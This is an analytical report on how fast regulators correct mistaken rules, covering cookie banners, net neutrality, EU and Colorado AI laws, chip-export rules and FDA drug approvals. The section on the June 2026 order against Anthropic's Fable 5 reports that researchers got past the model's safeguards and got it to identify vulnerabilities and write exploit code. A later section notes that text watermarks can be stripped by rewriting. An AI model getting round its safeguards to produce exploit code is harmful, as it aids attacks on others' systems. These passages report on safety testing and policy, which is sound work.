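Cookie banners annoy nearly everyone but, unlike FOSTA, have almost no determined opponents. Cookies are small files that websites store on visitors' devices, and many companies use them to follow people from site to site. A 2002 EU directive gave people the right to refuse them. A 2009 amendment, which member states had to apply from 25 May 2011, required websites to get consent before storing cookies, except those strictly necessary to provide what the visitor asked for.

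Governments were slow to work out what the cookie rule meant. The Bundesrat paper shows that in 2011 Germany was still waiting for the outcome of European talks, which included self-regulation by advertisers, before deciding whether to legislate further. Websites mostly responded with pop-up banners. In January 2017 the European Commission concluded that the rule had not achieved its aim, because people were accepting cookies without understanding them.

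Suppose 400 million Europeans each spend 15 seconds a day on banners. Together they lose about 600 million hours a year, but each person loses only an hour and a half, and nobody hires a lawyer or changes their vote over that. The decongestant phenylephrine presents the same problem. But advertisers, publishers and privacy groups have a lot at stake in the wording of any new rule, so they lobby over it.

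The Commission's 2017 remedy would have let people set their preferences once in their browser. Almost everyone wanted this change, but it was part of a much larger regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. Because of disputes about other parts of the regulation, governments took four years just to agree on a negotiating position, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the whole proposal.

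The Commission tried again on 19 November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would let websites use cookies without consent for a few low-risk purposes, such as security and counting their own visitors. People could refuse all other cookies with one click, and a site could not ask again for six months. Websites would eventually have to follow an automatic signal from the browser, but news publishers would be exempt because they depend on advertising.

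These changes would remove many banners, but the European Parliament and the Council must first agree to them. Browser makers would then get years to build the signal. The Commission has also bundled the changes with contested amendments to data protection law, including a narrower definition of personal data, and that could delay the repair a second time.

### Four reversals of net neutrality

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The US Federal Communications Commission adopted strict rules on 26 February 2015, reversing its earlier decision to regulate broadband lightly. It voted to repeal them on 14 December 2017 and to restore them on 25 April 2024. A federal appeals court suspended the restored rules before providers had to follow them, and struck them down on 2 January 2025.

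All three FCC votes were 3–2 along party lines, and each followed a change of president, a change in the commission's majority, or pressure from the White House. The court ruled only that the law did not give the FCC the power to regulate broadband this way. It did not consider whether the rules helped anyone.

The FCC chose the better policy in 2015 and 2024 if the rules do more good than harm, while the 2017 repeal and the 2025 judgment led to the better policy if they do more harm. Two of the four changes were therefore probably improvements, at least on paper. But none was a correction, because none followed good evidence that the existing policy was a mistake.

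The evidence was inconclusive. Opponents said the rules discouraged providers from investing in their networks, but investment seemed to rise or fall depending on which companies and years an analyst chose. Supporters feared widespread blocking after the repeal, but it did not happen. That might mean the rules were unnecessary, or that providers held back because California had passed its own rules and the government might restore the federal ones.

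Public consultation did not settle the dispute over net neutrality either. The FCC received more than 22 million comments before it repealed the rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for millions of the fake comments supporting repeal, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million opposing it.

The reversals caused problems whichever policy was better. The FCC and the industry repeated the same rulemaking and lawsuits, and providers had to plan for rules that might last only one presidential term. When there were no federal rules, states passed their own laws, and providers had to comply with each one separately. The number of reversals is a poor measure of how fast the FCC corrected its mistakes, because in ten years it never found out whether it had been wrong.

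### Why harm to speech is hard to detect

The effects of an internet law are harder to measure than deaths from a drug or a stock market crash, which an exchange can time to the second, because nobody can count the posts people decided not to write or the companies they decided not to start. Internet laws also usually apply to a whole country at once, so researchers have no comparison group like the thousand American shares that the SEC exempted from its short-selling rule. Germany could measure its results more easily than most, because the police could check each reported web address a few weeks later to see whether the images had gone.

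Harm to competition is only a little easier to observe than harm to speech. At the Senate hearing, Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who directs Stanford's work on platform regulation, described a video site very like YouTube that went bankrupt while winning a lawsuit over its users' uploads. The bankruptcy is observable, but we can only guess whether the site would have become a serious rival to YouTube. Keller also said that platforms receive huge numbers of false demands to remove lawful material and have strong incentives to comply. Outsiders mostly cannot see which removals were mistaken.

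Disagreement about harm makes the detection lag uncertain. FOSTA's critics could date detection to the GAO report in June 2021, a little over three years after the law began. Its supporters might date it to August 2025, when an appeals court ruled that Twitter was immune from trafficking claims by a boy whose abuse images it had failed to remove. The lag would then be more than twice as long.

Better access to data would make mistaken rules easier to find. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, told the senators that people who study platforms risk serious legal liability, and asked Congress to protect those who do so in the public interest. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to publish machine-readable reports on the material they remove, which should at least make sudden changes in removals easier to notice.

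## How quickly have AI rules been corrected so far?

Governments have changed several AI rules within two years of making them, and lifted two emergency measures within a month, but few of these changes count as corrections. In most cases the government acted before the rule had applied to anyone, so there was little evidence that the rule was a mistake. Germany had similarly dropped its web-blocking law without blocking a site.

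### How ChatGPT changed the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses and set detailed duties for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A company selling a hiring tool would have to check its training data, document how the tool worked and make sure a person could oversee it. The draft put almost no duties on sellers of spam filters.

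The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, which suits systems with one main use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people soon used it to write code, draft contracts and summarise job applications. Under the draft, OpenAI could have said that it had not designed ChatGPT for hiring. A small firm that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's model would have carried the legal duties, but it could not have inspected the model's training data.

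Lawmakers had noticed this gap before ChatGPT. The Council's version of the Act, adopted only six days after the release, already covered general-purpose systems. ChatGPT made the problem urgent, and in December 2023 the negotiators agreed on separate duties for general-purpose models. Every developer must document its models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks and reduce them. The Act became law in June 2024, and these duties took effect in August 2025.

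After ChatGPT appeared, EU lawmakers kept the AI Act's list of high-risk uses and put new duties beside it. "Collapsed" is therefore too strong a word for what happened to the risk-based approach, though law professor Thibault Schrepel uses it in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*. Lawmakers were also lucky that the flaw came to light while the Act was still a draft, before it could do any harm as law. If ChatGPT had come out two years later, they would have had to amend an Act they had just passed.

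### Postponing the high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Act states these duties broadly, for example that a system must be appropriately accurate, and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. But the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline, and many governments were late in choosing authorities to enforce the Act.

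The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025, would have tied the start of the duties to the standards. Once the Commission had confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance were available, companies would have had six months to comply for uses such as hiring, and twelve months for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Without that confirmation, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

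The European Parliament and the Council made those backstops the fixed start dates. They hoped this would make the law clearer and more predictable, according to the legal news service Out-Law. If the standards are ready in January 2027, the duties for hiring tools will start five months later than they could have under the Commission's plan. In return, companies can prepare for a known date. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same problem as in 2026. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says only that the Commission should make sure the supporting measures are ready in time.

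The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

The evidence for a delay was fairly good, because the missing standards were a matter of public record. But the Commission did not weigh the benefits of the delay against the harm it could cause. It estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million, and said there were no policy options that an impact assessment could meaningfully compare. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since the requirements stayed the same. Yet someone rejected by a biased hiring tool in 2027 will not have the protection that the Act was due to provide from August 2026.

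The postponement will also have effects after it ends, because it gives companies another 16 months to get hiring tools onto the market under an exemption. A company that sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU only postponed its problem. Schrepel had argued before the amendment that a pause merely delays rigid rules unless lawmakers also make them easier to adjust.

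The EU replies that the timetable was the main fault. In its amending regulation, it attributes higher-than-expected compliance costs to delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities, and aims to fix this without lowering protection. The amendment also left much of the Act in force, including the existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). Raposo may still be right that the high-risk duties are excessive, but nobody has had to comply with them yet, so both her case and the case for keeping them rest on forecasts.

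### Two changes that followed experience

The same amendment changed two parts of the Act in response to past events. One was a duty, in force since February 2025, for companies to make sure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. The Commission proposed dropping this duty and having governments promote training instead. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker version that requires companies to support their staff's learning but not to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

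The regulation's stated reasons for the change are that companies reported difficulties and that the training duty was a burden on smaller firms. This is evidence of the burden, but it does not show whether the training had helped anyone, for instance by teaching nurses when to distrust an automated alert. The change may have been a correction, but the published reasons are not enough to establish that.

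The case for the other change is better. In 2023 Spanish police investigated AI-generated nude images of more than twenty girls in the town of Almendralejo. The AI Act, adopted the following year, did not ban apps built to make such images, but the amendment does. It also bans other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. It bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material on the same terms.

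Almost everyone agrees that these images do harm, and the harm was visible before the EU acted. If the ban works, it therefore corrected rules that were too loose. It began to apply only on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it does.

### Colorado replaces a law that never took effect

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating when they help decide who gets a job, a loan or insurance. Governor Jared Polis signed it but warned that it would create a "complex compliance regime", and soon set up a working group to revise it. In 2025 the legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) recounts.

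In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI law. The state's attorney general agreed temporarily not to enforce it, and the court issued its order on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those in which a high-risk AI system is a substantial factor | Those that automated technology "materially influences" |
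| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care, a risk-management programme and impact assessments | None of these duties, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required when a company discovers discrimination | Not required |
| Rights of the person affected | Notice, reasons, correction of wrong data and an appeal | Notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data and human review where commercially reasonable |

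Under the old law, companies had to look for discrimination before it happened. The new law relies more on people who are turned down to ask why and challenge the result. An applicant may learn that software ranked her low, but she can't see how it ranked everyone else, so a pattern of discrimination may be harder to find.

Lawyers disagree about how much Colorado scaled back its AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) calls the new law significantly narrower. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports an analysis that finds the new law covers more kinds of technology and that a company may not escape it simply by having a person make the final decision. Both can be right, since the new law may apply to more companies but require less of each.

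Even Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, said at the signing of its replacement that the original had been "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). But no company had ever had to follow the original law, so its benefits and the costs critics described were both forecasts.

### The chip-export rule of 2025

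The Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule let close allies buy advanced American AI chips fairly freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and continued to bar rivals such as China. Companies were due to comply from 15 May. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

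The Commerce Department said the AI Diffusion Rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, in a statement quoted by Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This was a prediction, because the rule's limits had never applied. The administration promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says its form and timing were still unknown. The change took four months and followed an election, so it was a policy reversal rather than a correction.

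Rescinding the rule also had a side effect that few people discussed at the time: the weights of the most advanced closed models never became a category of controlled exports, as the rule had provided, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. When Commerce wanted to restrict two AI models thirteen months later, it had to rely on a legal theory that was strained, by the essay's account.

### An order withdrawn after 18 days

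On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. According to Lawfare, no government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

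On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

Just Security notes that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit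 one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that all of them could write the same demonstration.

If that is the whole story, the order was an over-restriction. Anthropic made its main objection public the same evening, so the detection lag was a few hours and the decision lag was 18 days. Some of the harm outlasted the order because Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests from programmers.

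But the government may have known of a more serious danger. In that case, the mistake was releasing Fable, the department found it within three days, and it lifted the controls because Anthropic had repaired the safeguards. On the same timeline, the government would then have quickly and successfully corrected a case of too little restriction.

The order may also have been meant to pressure Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and more help testing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only that officials had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with American interests.

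The episode shows that the department can shut down a model in hours and reopen it in under three weeks, but outsiders can't tell whether the department made a mistake or what another developer should do to avoid the same order. By contrast, when the FDA revoked its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine, the main results of the trial behind the decision were public. Commerce had a reason for some secrecy, since a full account of the technique might have helped attackers, but it could have published a summary once Anthropic had blocked the technique.

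Other companies had to guess at the standard. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of another order makes such requests hard to refuse. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the June order as the mandatory preclearance that an executive order of 2 June had ruled out. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for new models, but in October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

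### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy had imposed a similar block three years earlier but published its reasons. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on that data, did not tell people how it used their information and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. In April the authority listed the changes it required, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data.

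The authority lifted the block because OpenAI had met public conditions, and the authority never said the block had been a mistake. Other European regulators investigated OpenAI without blocking ChatGPT, so a milder alternative was available. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. More Italians also began using tools that get around blocks, so some of the people the authority wanted to protect went on using ChatGPT.

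### Must AI companies mark text?

A disputed rule in the AI Act now requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. The amendment gave systems already on the market four more months, which ended on 2 December.

The duty is hardest to meet for text. A developer can hide a mark in a text by making the model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that a detector can find later. The pattern is harder to detect in a two-line message than in a long essay because there are fewer words to check. Rewriting the text with another model can also remove it. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed such a marking method but was worried about this kind of tampering and about stigmatising people who use AI to write in a second language.

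Critics conclude that the duty burdens honest users and fails to expose the fraudsters it targets. Supporters can answer that most people don't bother to remove a mark, so even a weak one would help a teacher or a website deal with large amounts of machine-written text. The Act also requires marks to be reliable only as far as technically feasible, so regulators can hold text to a lower standard than images.

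So far the EU has changed only the date. Researchers could test the complaint by measuring how many marks survive ordinary editing, how often detectors flag human writing as AI-generated, and whether anyone uses the results. Four months is too short to judge the complaint fairly, but if the critics are right, the detection lag began in August.

### What the dates show

The table takes the Council's vote on 29 June 2026 as the decision date for the three parts of the EU amendment.

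| Rule and alleged error | Evidence when it changed | Detection lag | Decision lag | Effect lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft of 2021: no duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT's many uses | None, because it was a draft | 18 months | 14 months | Repair of a draft |
| EU high-risk duties: start date too early | Missed deadline for standards | None, because they had not started | 14 months | 4 weeks | Probably a correction, but only of the date |
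| EU staff training duty: too burdensome | Companies' complaints | 9 months | 7 months | 4 weeks | Unclear |
| EU Act of 2024: no ban on apps that make nude images | Known victims | None, because the harm was already public | 2 years | 5 months | Correction |
| Colorado law of 2024: too burdensome | Forecasts | – | 2 years from the governor's warning | None | Reversal |
| US diffusion rule: too burdensome | Forecasts | – | 4 months from issue | None | Reversal |
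| US order of June 2026: danger too small to justify it | Unpublished | Hours, if it was an error | 18 days | 1 day | Unknown |
| Italian block on ChatGPT: too drastic | OpenAI met the conditions | – | 29 days in all | None | Conditions met |
| EU duty to mark text: marks too easy to remove | Not yet tested | Unknown | – | – | Unchanged |

The ban on apps that make nude images is the only clear correction in the table, because it followed harm people had already suffered. The other changes mostly responded to forecasts, compliance costs, a lawsuit or a new president.

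Changing a rule before it takes effect is sometimes sensible. If Colorado's impact assessments would have cost a great deal and prevented very little discrimination, the state avoided the whole loss. But the dates alone don't show whether that is true or whether the assessments would have worked well. The SEC ran a pilot before deciding a similar question about short selling. Colorado could have done the same by requiring the assessments from a few large employers for a year and counting how many biased hiring tools they found. Without such a trial, the next state to consider a similar law will have little more evidence than Colorado had in 2024.

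## Do fast-moving regulators correct themselves sooner than deliberative ones?

There is no good evidence that fast-moving regulators correct themselves sooner than deliberative ones. Some fast-moving regulators have reversed mistakes within days, but most of those mistakes were easy to undo. No study seems to have compared how long the two kinds of regulator take to correct similar errors. The closest evidence, from drug regulation, suggests, though not conclusively, that hurried decisions cause more problems later, but it contains very little information about which kind of regulator fixes problems sooner.

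### Why a simple comparison misleads

A regulator can adopt rules quickly and correct them slowly. After the flash crash of 2010, the SEC approved trading pauses in 35 days, but a later fault in how paused shares reopened took 27 months to fix. The reverse also happens. The European Union spent more than three years passing its AI Act, then agreed within about seven months to postpone the high-risk duties because their start date was close.

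Fast bodies also tend to use measures that are easy to undo. A ministry that wants to act this week issues an order or a suspension, which it can usually end with another order. A legislature passes statutes that create offices, rights and criminal offences, and these are harder to undo. A ranking of the two by average correction time is therefore partly a comparison of orders with statutes. This is a form of selection bias, because the cases differ in more than how fast the body acts.

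How quickly the FDA corrects itself depends heavily on the type of regulatory measure. It revoked its emergency authorisation of hydroxychloroquine ten days after the main trial result, but took four years after the failed trial to withdraw its approval of Makena, whose maker had a right to a hearing.

Another bias comes from errors that nobody looks for. Suppose two regulators each approve 100 products. The first makes 10 mistakes and searches hard for them. It withdraws nine of those products, taking four years on average because some of the faults are subtle. The second makes 20 mistakes but acts only when newspapers report deaths. It withdraws the four worst products within a year. The second regulator has fewer withdrawals and a much shorter average correction time, but it has left 16 bad products on sale, compared with one for the first.

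Counting reversals instead doesn't solve the problem, because a regulator can reverse itself without good evidence of a mistake, as happened with net neutrality.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Researchers can study the effects of time pressure at the FDA because Congress gave the agency deadlines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA aims to finish nine reviews in ten on time. The deadline for most drugs was 12 months, cut to 10 in 1997. For priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, it was six months. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. It had faced no such deadlines in the two decades before the law.

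In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) began by looking at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug it had not yet approved. Once the six-month limit applied, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as high as in the eighth. Before 1992, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

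They then followed 337 drugs after approval and compared those the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with the rest. Their statistical model adjusted for the disease, the year of application, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience with the FDA.

| Later event | Odds for near-deadline drugs, relative to other drugs |
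|---|---|
| New boxed warning, the most severe kind on an American label | 3.27 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 |
| End of sales of one or more dosage forms | 1.54 (could be chance) |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When an event is rare, an odds ratio of 3 means it is roughly three times as likely. Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so the figure of 6.92 is probably imprecise.

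Carpenter and his co-authors suspect the deadline rushes the last stage of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage known risks. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, Carpenter adds that the FDA worries about its reputation, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches.

The FDA has contested this work from the start. When Carpenter and two other colleagues published an earlier version in 2008, the agency's head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, replied that the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency also found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings but said that the FDA's own records also omitted many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains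 Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after corrections, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs later received a boxed warning or left the market, against 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the gap narrowed but remained large.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli raised a more serious challenge to the 2012 paper in *Time Enough for Safety*. They report that the paper's data contained several clear errors and that its model left out obvious factors that could explain the pattern. After cleaning the data and including those factors, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had argued the agency's side in 2008, which is a reason to want an independent check but not to dismiss the result.

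A different team, Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues (2017), found some support for Carpenter in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, a study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety problems came to light 1.9 times as often in drugs approved near the review deadline, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.1. But drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest, so a short review doesn't seem dangerous in itself.

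One explanation is that reviewers finish quickly when the evidence is clear and argue over doubtful drugs until time runs out. If so, the near-deadline drugs were riskier from the start, and the deadline did less harm than it appears to. Carpenter's 2008 team looked for signs of this and, according to Harvard Magazine, found that near-deadline drugs were no more likely than others to be the first of their kind or to have gone before an advisory panel. Those are rough measures of doubt, so they can't rule the explanation out.

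Officials also rush when no law requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea together issued nearly 19% of their drug approvals in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months and before national holidays, and their working paper links those drugs to more hospital admissions and deaths. The FDA replied that only about 12% of its approvals of entirely new drugs fall in December, according to *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* in Becker's Hospital Review. The five regulators follow quite different procedures, so a deliberative process probably doesn't protect against a year-end rush.

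This research concerns how many errors regulators make, and none of it shows how long those errors last. A safety withdrawal both indicates a mistake and corrects it, so a regulator that withdrew more of the drugs it approved near a deadline might have made more mistakes with them or watched them more closely.

Timing withdrawals alone would also miss most of what regulators do about a drug's risks. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved on early evidence between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. It added new warnings to 33 labels, but only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. A new warning doesn't always mean the approval was a mistake, but a label that leaves out a serious risk can do harm until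 someone changes it.

### Cancer drugs in the United States and China

Comparing two regulators that made similar decisions avoids some of these problems. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* does this for the United States and China, using cancer drugs that each country approved provisionally after trials in which every patient received the drug. Its data run through August 2025.

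| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional approvals | 161 | 105 |
| Converted to regular approval | 71 | 25 |
| Withdrawn | 23 | 2 |
| Still awaiting confirmation | 67 | 78 |
| Awaiting confirmation and past the trial deadline | 18 | 4 |

China looks better on the last line, with 5% of its pending approvals overdue, compared with 27% of American ones. It may have withdrawn only two approvals because careful review kept mistakes low, or because poor monitoring left them undetected. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, used Canadian withdrawals to assess both how well drugs were reviewed before sale and how well they were monitored afterwards.

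China may in fact have made fewer mistakes. Many of these drugs reached China only after trials elsewhere had shown that they worked. The drugs that later won regular approval there had also produced stronger early results, with tumours responding in a median of 56% of patients, compared with 38% for their counterparts in the United States.

There is also reason to suspect that China's regulator is weak at detecting failures. The FDA usually told companies what the confirmatory trial had to measure, such as how long patients lived. Of the 69 Chinese approvals whose conditions the study could examine, 67 named no such measure. A company that can choose its own measure can more easily avoid an obvious failure.

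Much of the difference may be due to the American programme being older. It began in 1992, while China's approvals grew mainly between 2020 and 2022 and its first withdrawal came in 2024. American withdrawals took five years on average, so a mistaken Chinese approval from 2022 would usually still be in force even if China withdrew approvals just as quickly. Most Chinese companies also had three to five years to finish their trials, and many of those deadlines had not yet arrived.

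The 38 approvals that both countries granted for the same or similar cancers make a fairer comparison. The FDA reviewed these drugs in a median of 208 days and China in 344. The United States later withdrew four of the approvals and China one, so at least three that the United States withdrew were still in force in China. The faster reviewer withdrew more, but with so few withdrawals chance could explain the difference, and China had approved the drugs three years later on average. A longer review also isn't necessarily more deliberative, since an application can wait months in a queue.

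### One liver drug, two regulators

Obeticholic acid, sold as Ocaliva, treats a rare disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts in the liver. American and European regulators provisionally approved it in 2016 after a trial showed that it lowered two markers of liver damage in the blood. The company then had to show that patients did better on the drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Ocaliva* reports that they did not in the confirmatory trial, where patients on the drug died, needed a transplant or suffered liver failure at 1.01 times the rate of patients on a placebo. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.68 and 1.51, so the trial neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out.

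The agency's medicines committee recommended on 27 June 2024 that the EU revoke the authorisation, and the European Commission did so on 30 August. Five days later the president of the EU's General Court suspended the revocation, which Fortuna (2024) called unusual. The president cancelled the suspension on 26 November, and the revocation took effect again. The process took five months from the committee's recommendation, and the court's suspension lasted for nearly three of them. Patients already taking the drug could still get it from the company through special programmes.

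In the United States, the FDA acted earlier on one danger. In 2021 it told doctors not to give Ocaliva to patients with advanced cirrhosis, after finding 25 cases of serious liver injury, according to epocrates' *Manufacturer pulls Ocaliva from U.S. market at request of FDA* (2025). In 2024 its outside advisers could not confirm that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the FDA refused full approval, according to BioSpace's *Intercept Withdraws Embattled Liver Drug from US Market*. The drug kept its provisional approval and stayed on sale until 11 September 2025, when its maker, Intercept, announced that it would withdraw the drug at the FDA's request. Intercept said it still disagreed with the agency about the balance of benefit and risk, according to Fierce Pharma's *Intercept, after many setbacks, pulls liver disease drug Ocaliva in US*.

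The EU therefore finished about nine and a half months before the United States, even though a court had interrupted it. Yet the FDA normally approves drugs faster. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* reports a median review time of 9.6 months for the FDA and 14.1 months for the European agency, for new drugs that either agency approved between 2014 and 2018. The Ocaliva case suggests the opposite of what the shared cancer drugs suggest. But it is only one drug, and the EU is not always so quick. It took eighteen months to end the authorisation of Translarna after its committee first recommended doing so.

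### Do slow procedures keep bad rules in force?

Changing a rule, unlike changing a drug approval, usually means repeating the whole rulemaking process. In 1992 the American law professor Thomas McGarity argued that federal rulemaking had "ossified" because courts, the White House and Congress had asked for so much analysis that agencies took years to issue a major rule. He also thought an agency that had struggled to issue a rule would be reluctant to reopen it, even if the rule was working badly.

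Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this claim and found less delay than it implied. In a 2010 article, they concluded that added procedures did not generally stop federal agencies from acting, or from acting in reasonable time. Two years later, they examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990 and found only weak evidence of ossification.

Their results are a good reason to doubt that American agencies are paralysed, but they are weaker evidence about correction. An agency that decides amending a bad rule is too much trouble never starts, so the case is missing from data on how long amendments take. A figure for all rules also mixes routine updates with the large, contested rules that McGarity had in mind.

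Congress can push agencies to move faster. Gersen and O'Connell, in *Deadlines In Administrative Law*, describe control over timing as a basic tool for directing agencies, one that scholars had largely overlooked. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that Congress can set binding deadlines and penalties, and that people harmed by delay can sue, but only over action the agency has a duty to take. An agency often has no duty to amend a rule that has turned out badly, so people harmed by the rule may be unable to sue over the delay. A deadline for corrections might help them, though if Carpenter is right it could also produce hurried corrections.

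### What an extra approval costs

A veto point is a person or body whose agreement a decision needs. Suppose an agency needs three approvals to change a rule, and each takes four months. Adopting a rule then takes a year, and so does repealing it. A fourth approval lengthens both to sixteen months and makes both less likely. If each approver independently agrees to 80% of proposals, the chance that a proposal passes falls from 51% to 41%, whether it would create a good rule or remove a bad one.

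The extra approval may still be worthwhile if it prevents enough errors, but it has to prevent a much larger share of them when a body corrects itself quickly. Suppose it adds six months to each correction. The hypothetical deliberative body would then take 30 months to correct an error instead of 24. Ignoring permanent damage, the approval would have to prevent a fifth of that body's errors to offset the delay, because four-fifths as many errors would each last five-quarters as long. The hypothetical fast body would take nine months instead of three, so the approval would have to prevent two-thirds of its errors.

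Adopting a rule and removing it don't always require the same approvals. The EU's Data Retention Directive needed the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, but the Court of Justice struck it down on its own. Removing a rule can also be harder than adopting it, because people come to depend on it.

### Finding errors and acting on them

Deliberation helps most with detecting mistakes. Consultation and long negotiation can expose a fault before a rule does any harm, as when ChatGPT appeared while the AI Act was still a draft. But China's securities commission published a draft of its circuit breaker rule and still missed the flaw that closed the market twice in four days.

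Written reasons help after a decision is adopted because outsiders can check them against what happens. The European Medicines Agency published the trial result behind its advice on Ocaliva, so doctors and patients can judge whether the advice was right. By contrast, the US Commerce Department never published its reasons for restricting two Anthropic models in June 2026. Formal procedures also let outsiders demand a review, although an answer can take a long time, as it did for the two researchers who petitioned the FDA about phenylephrine.

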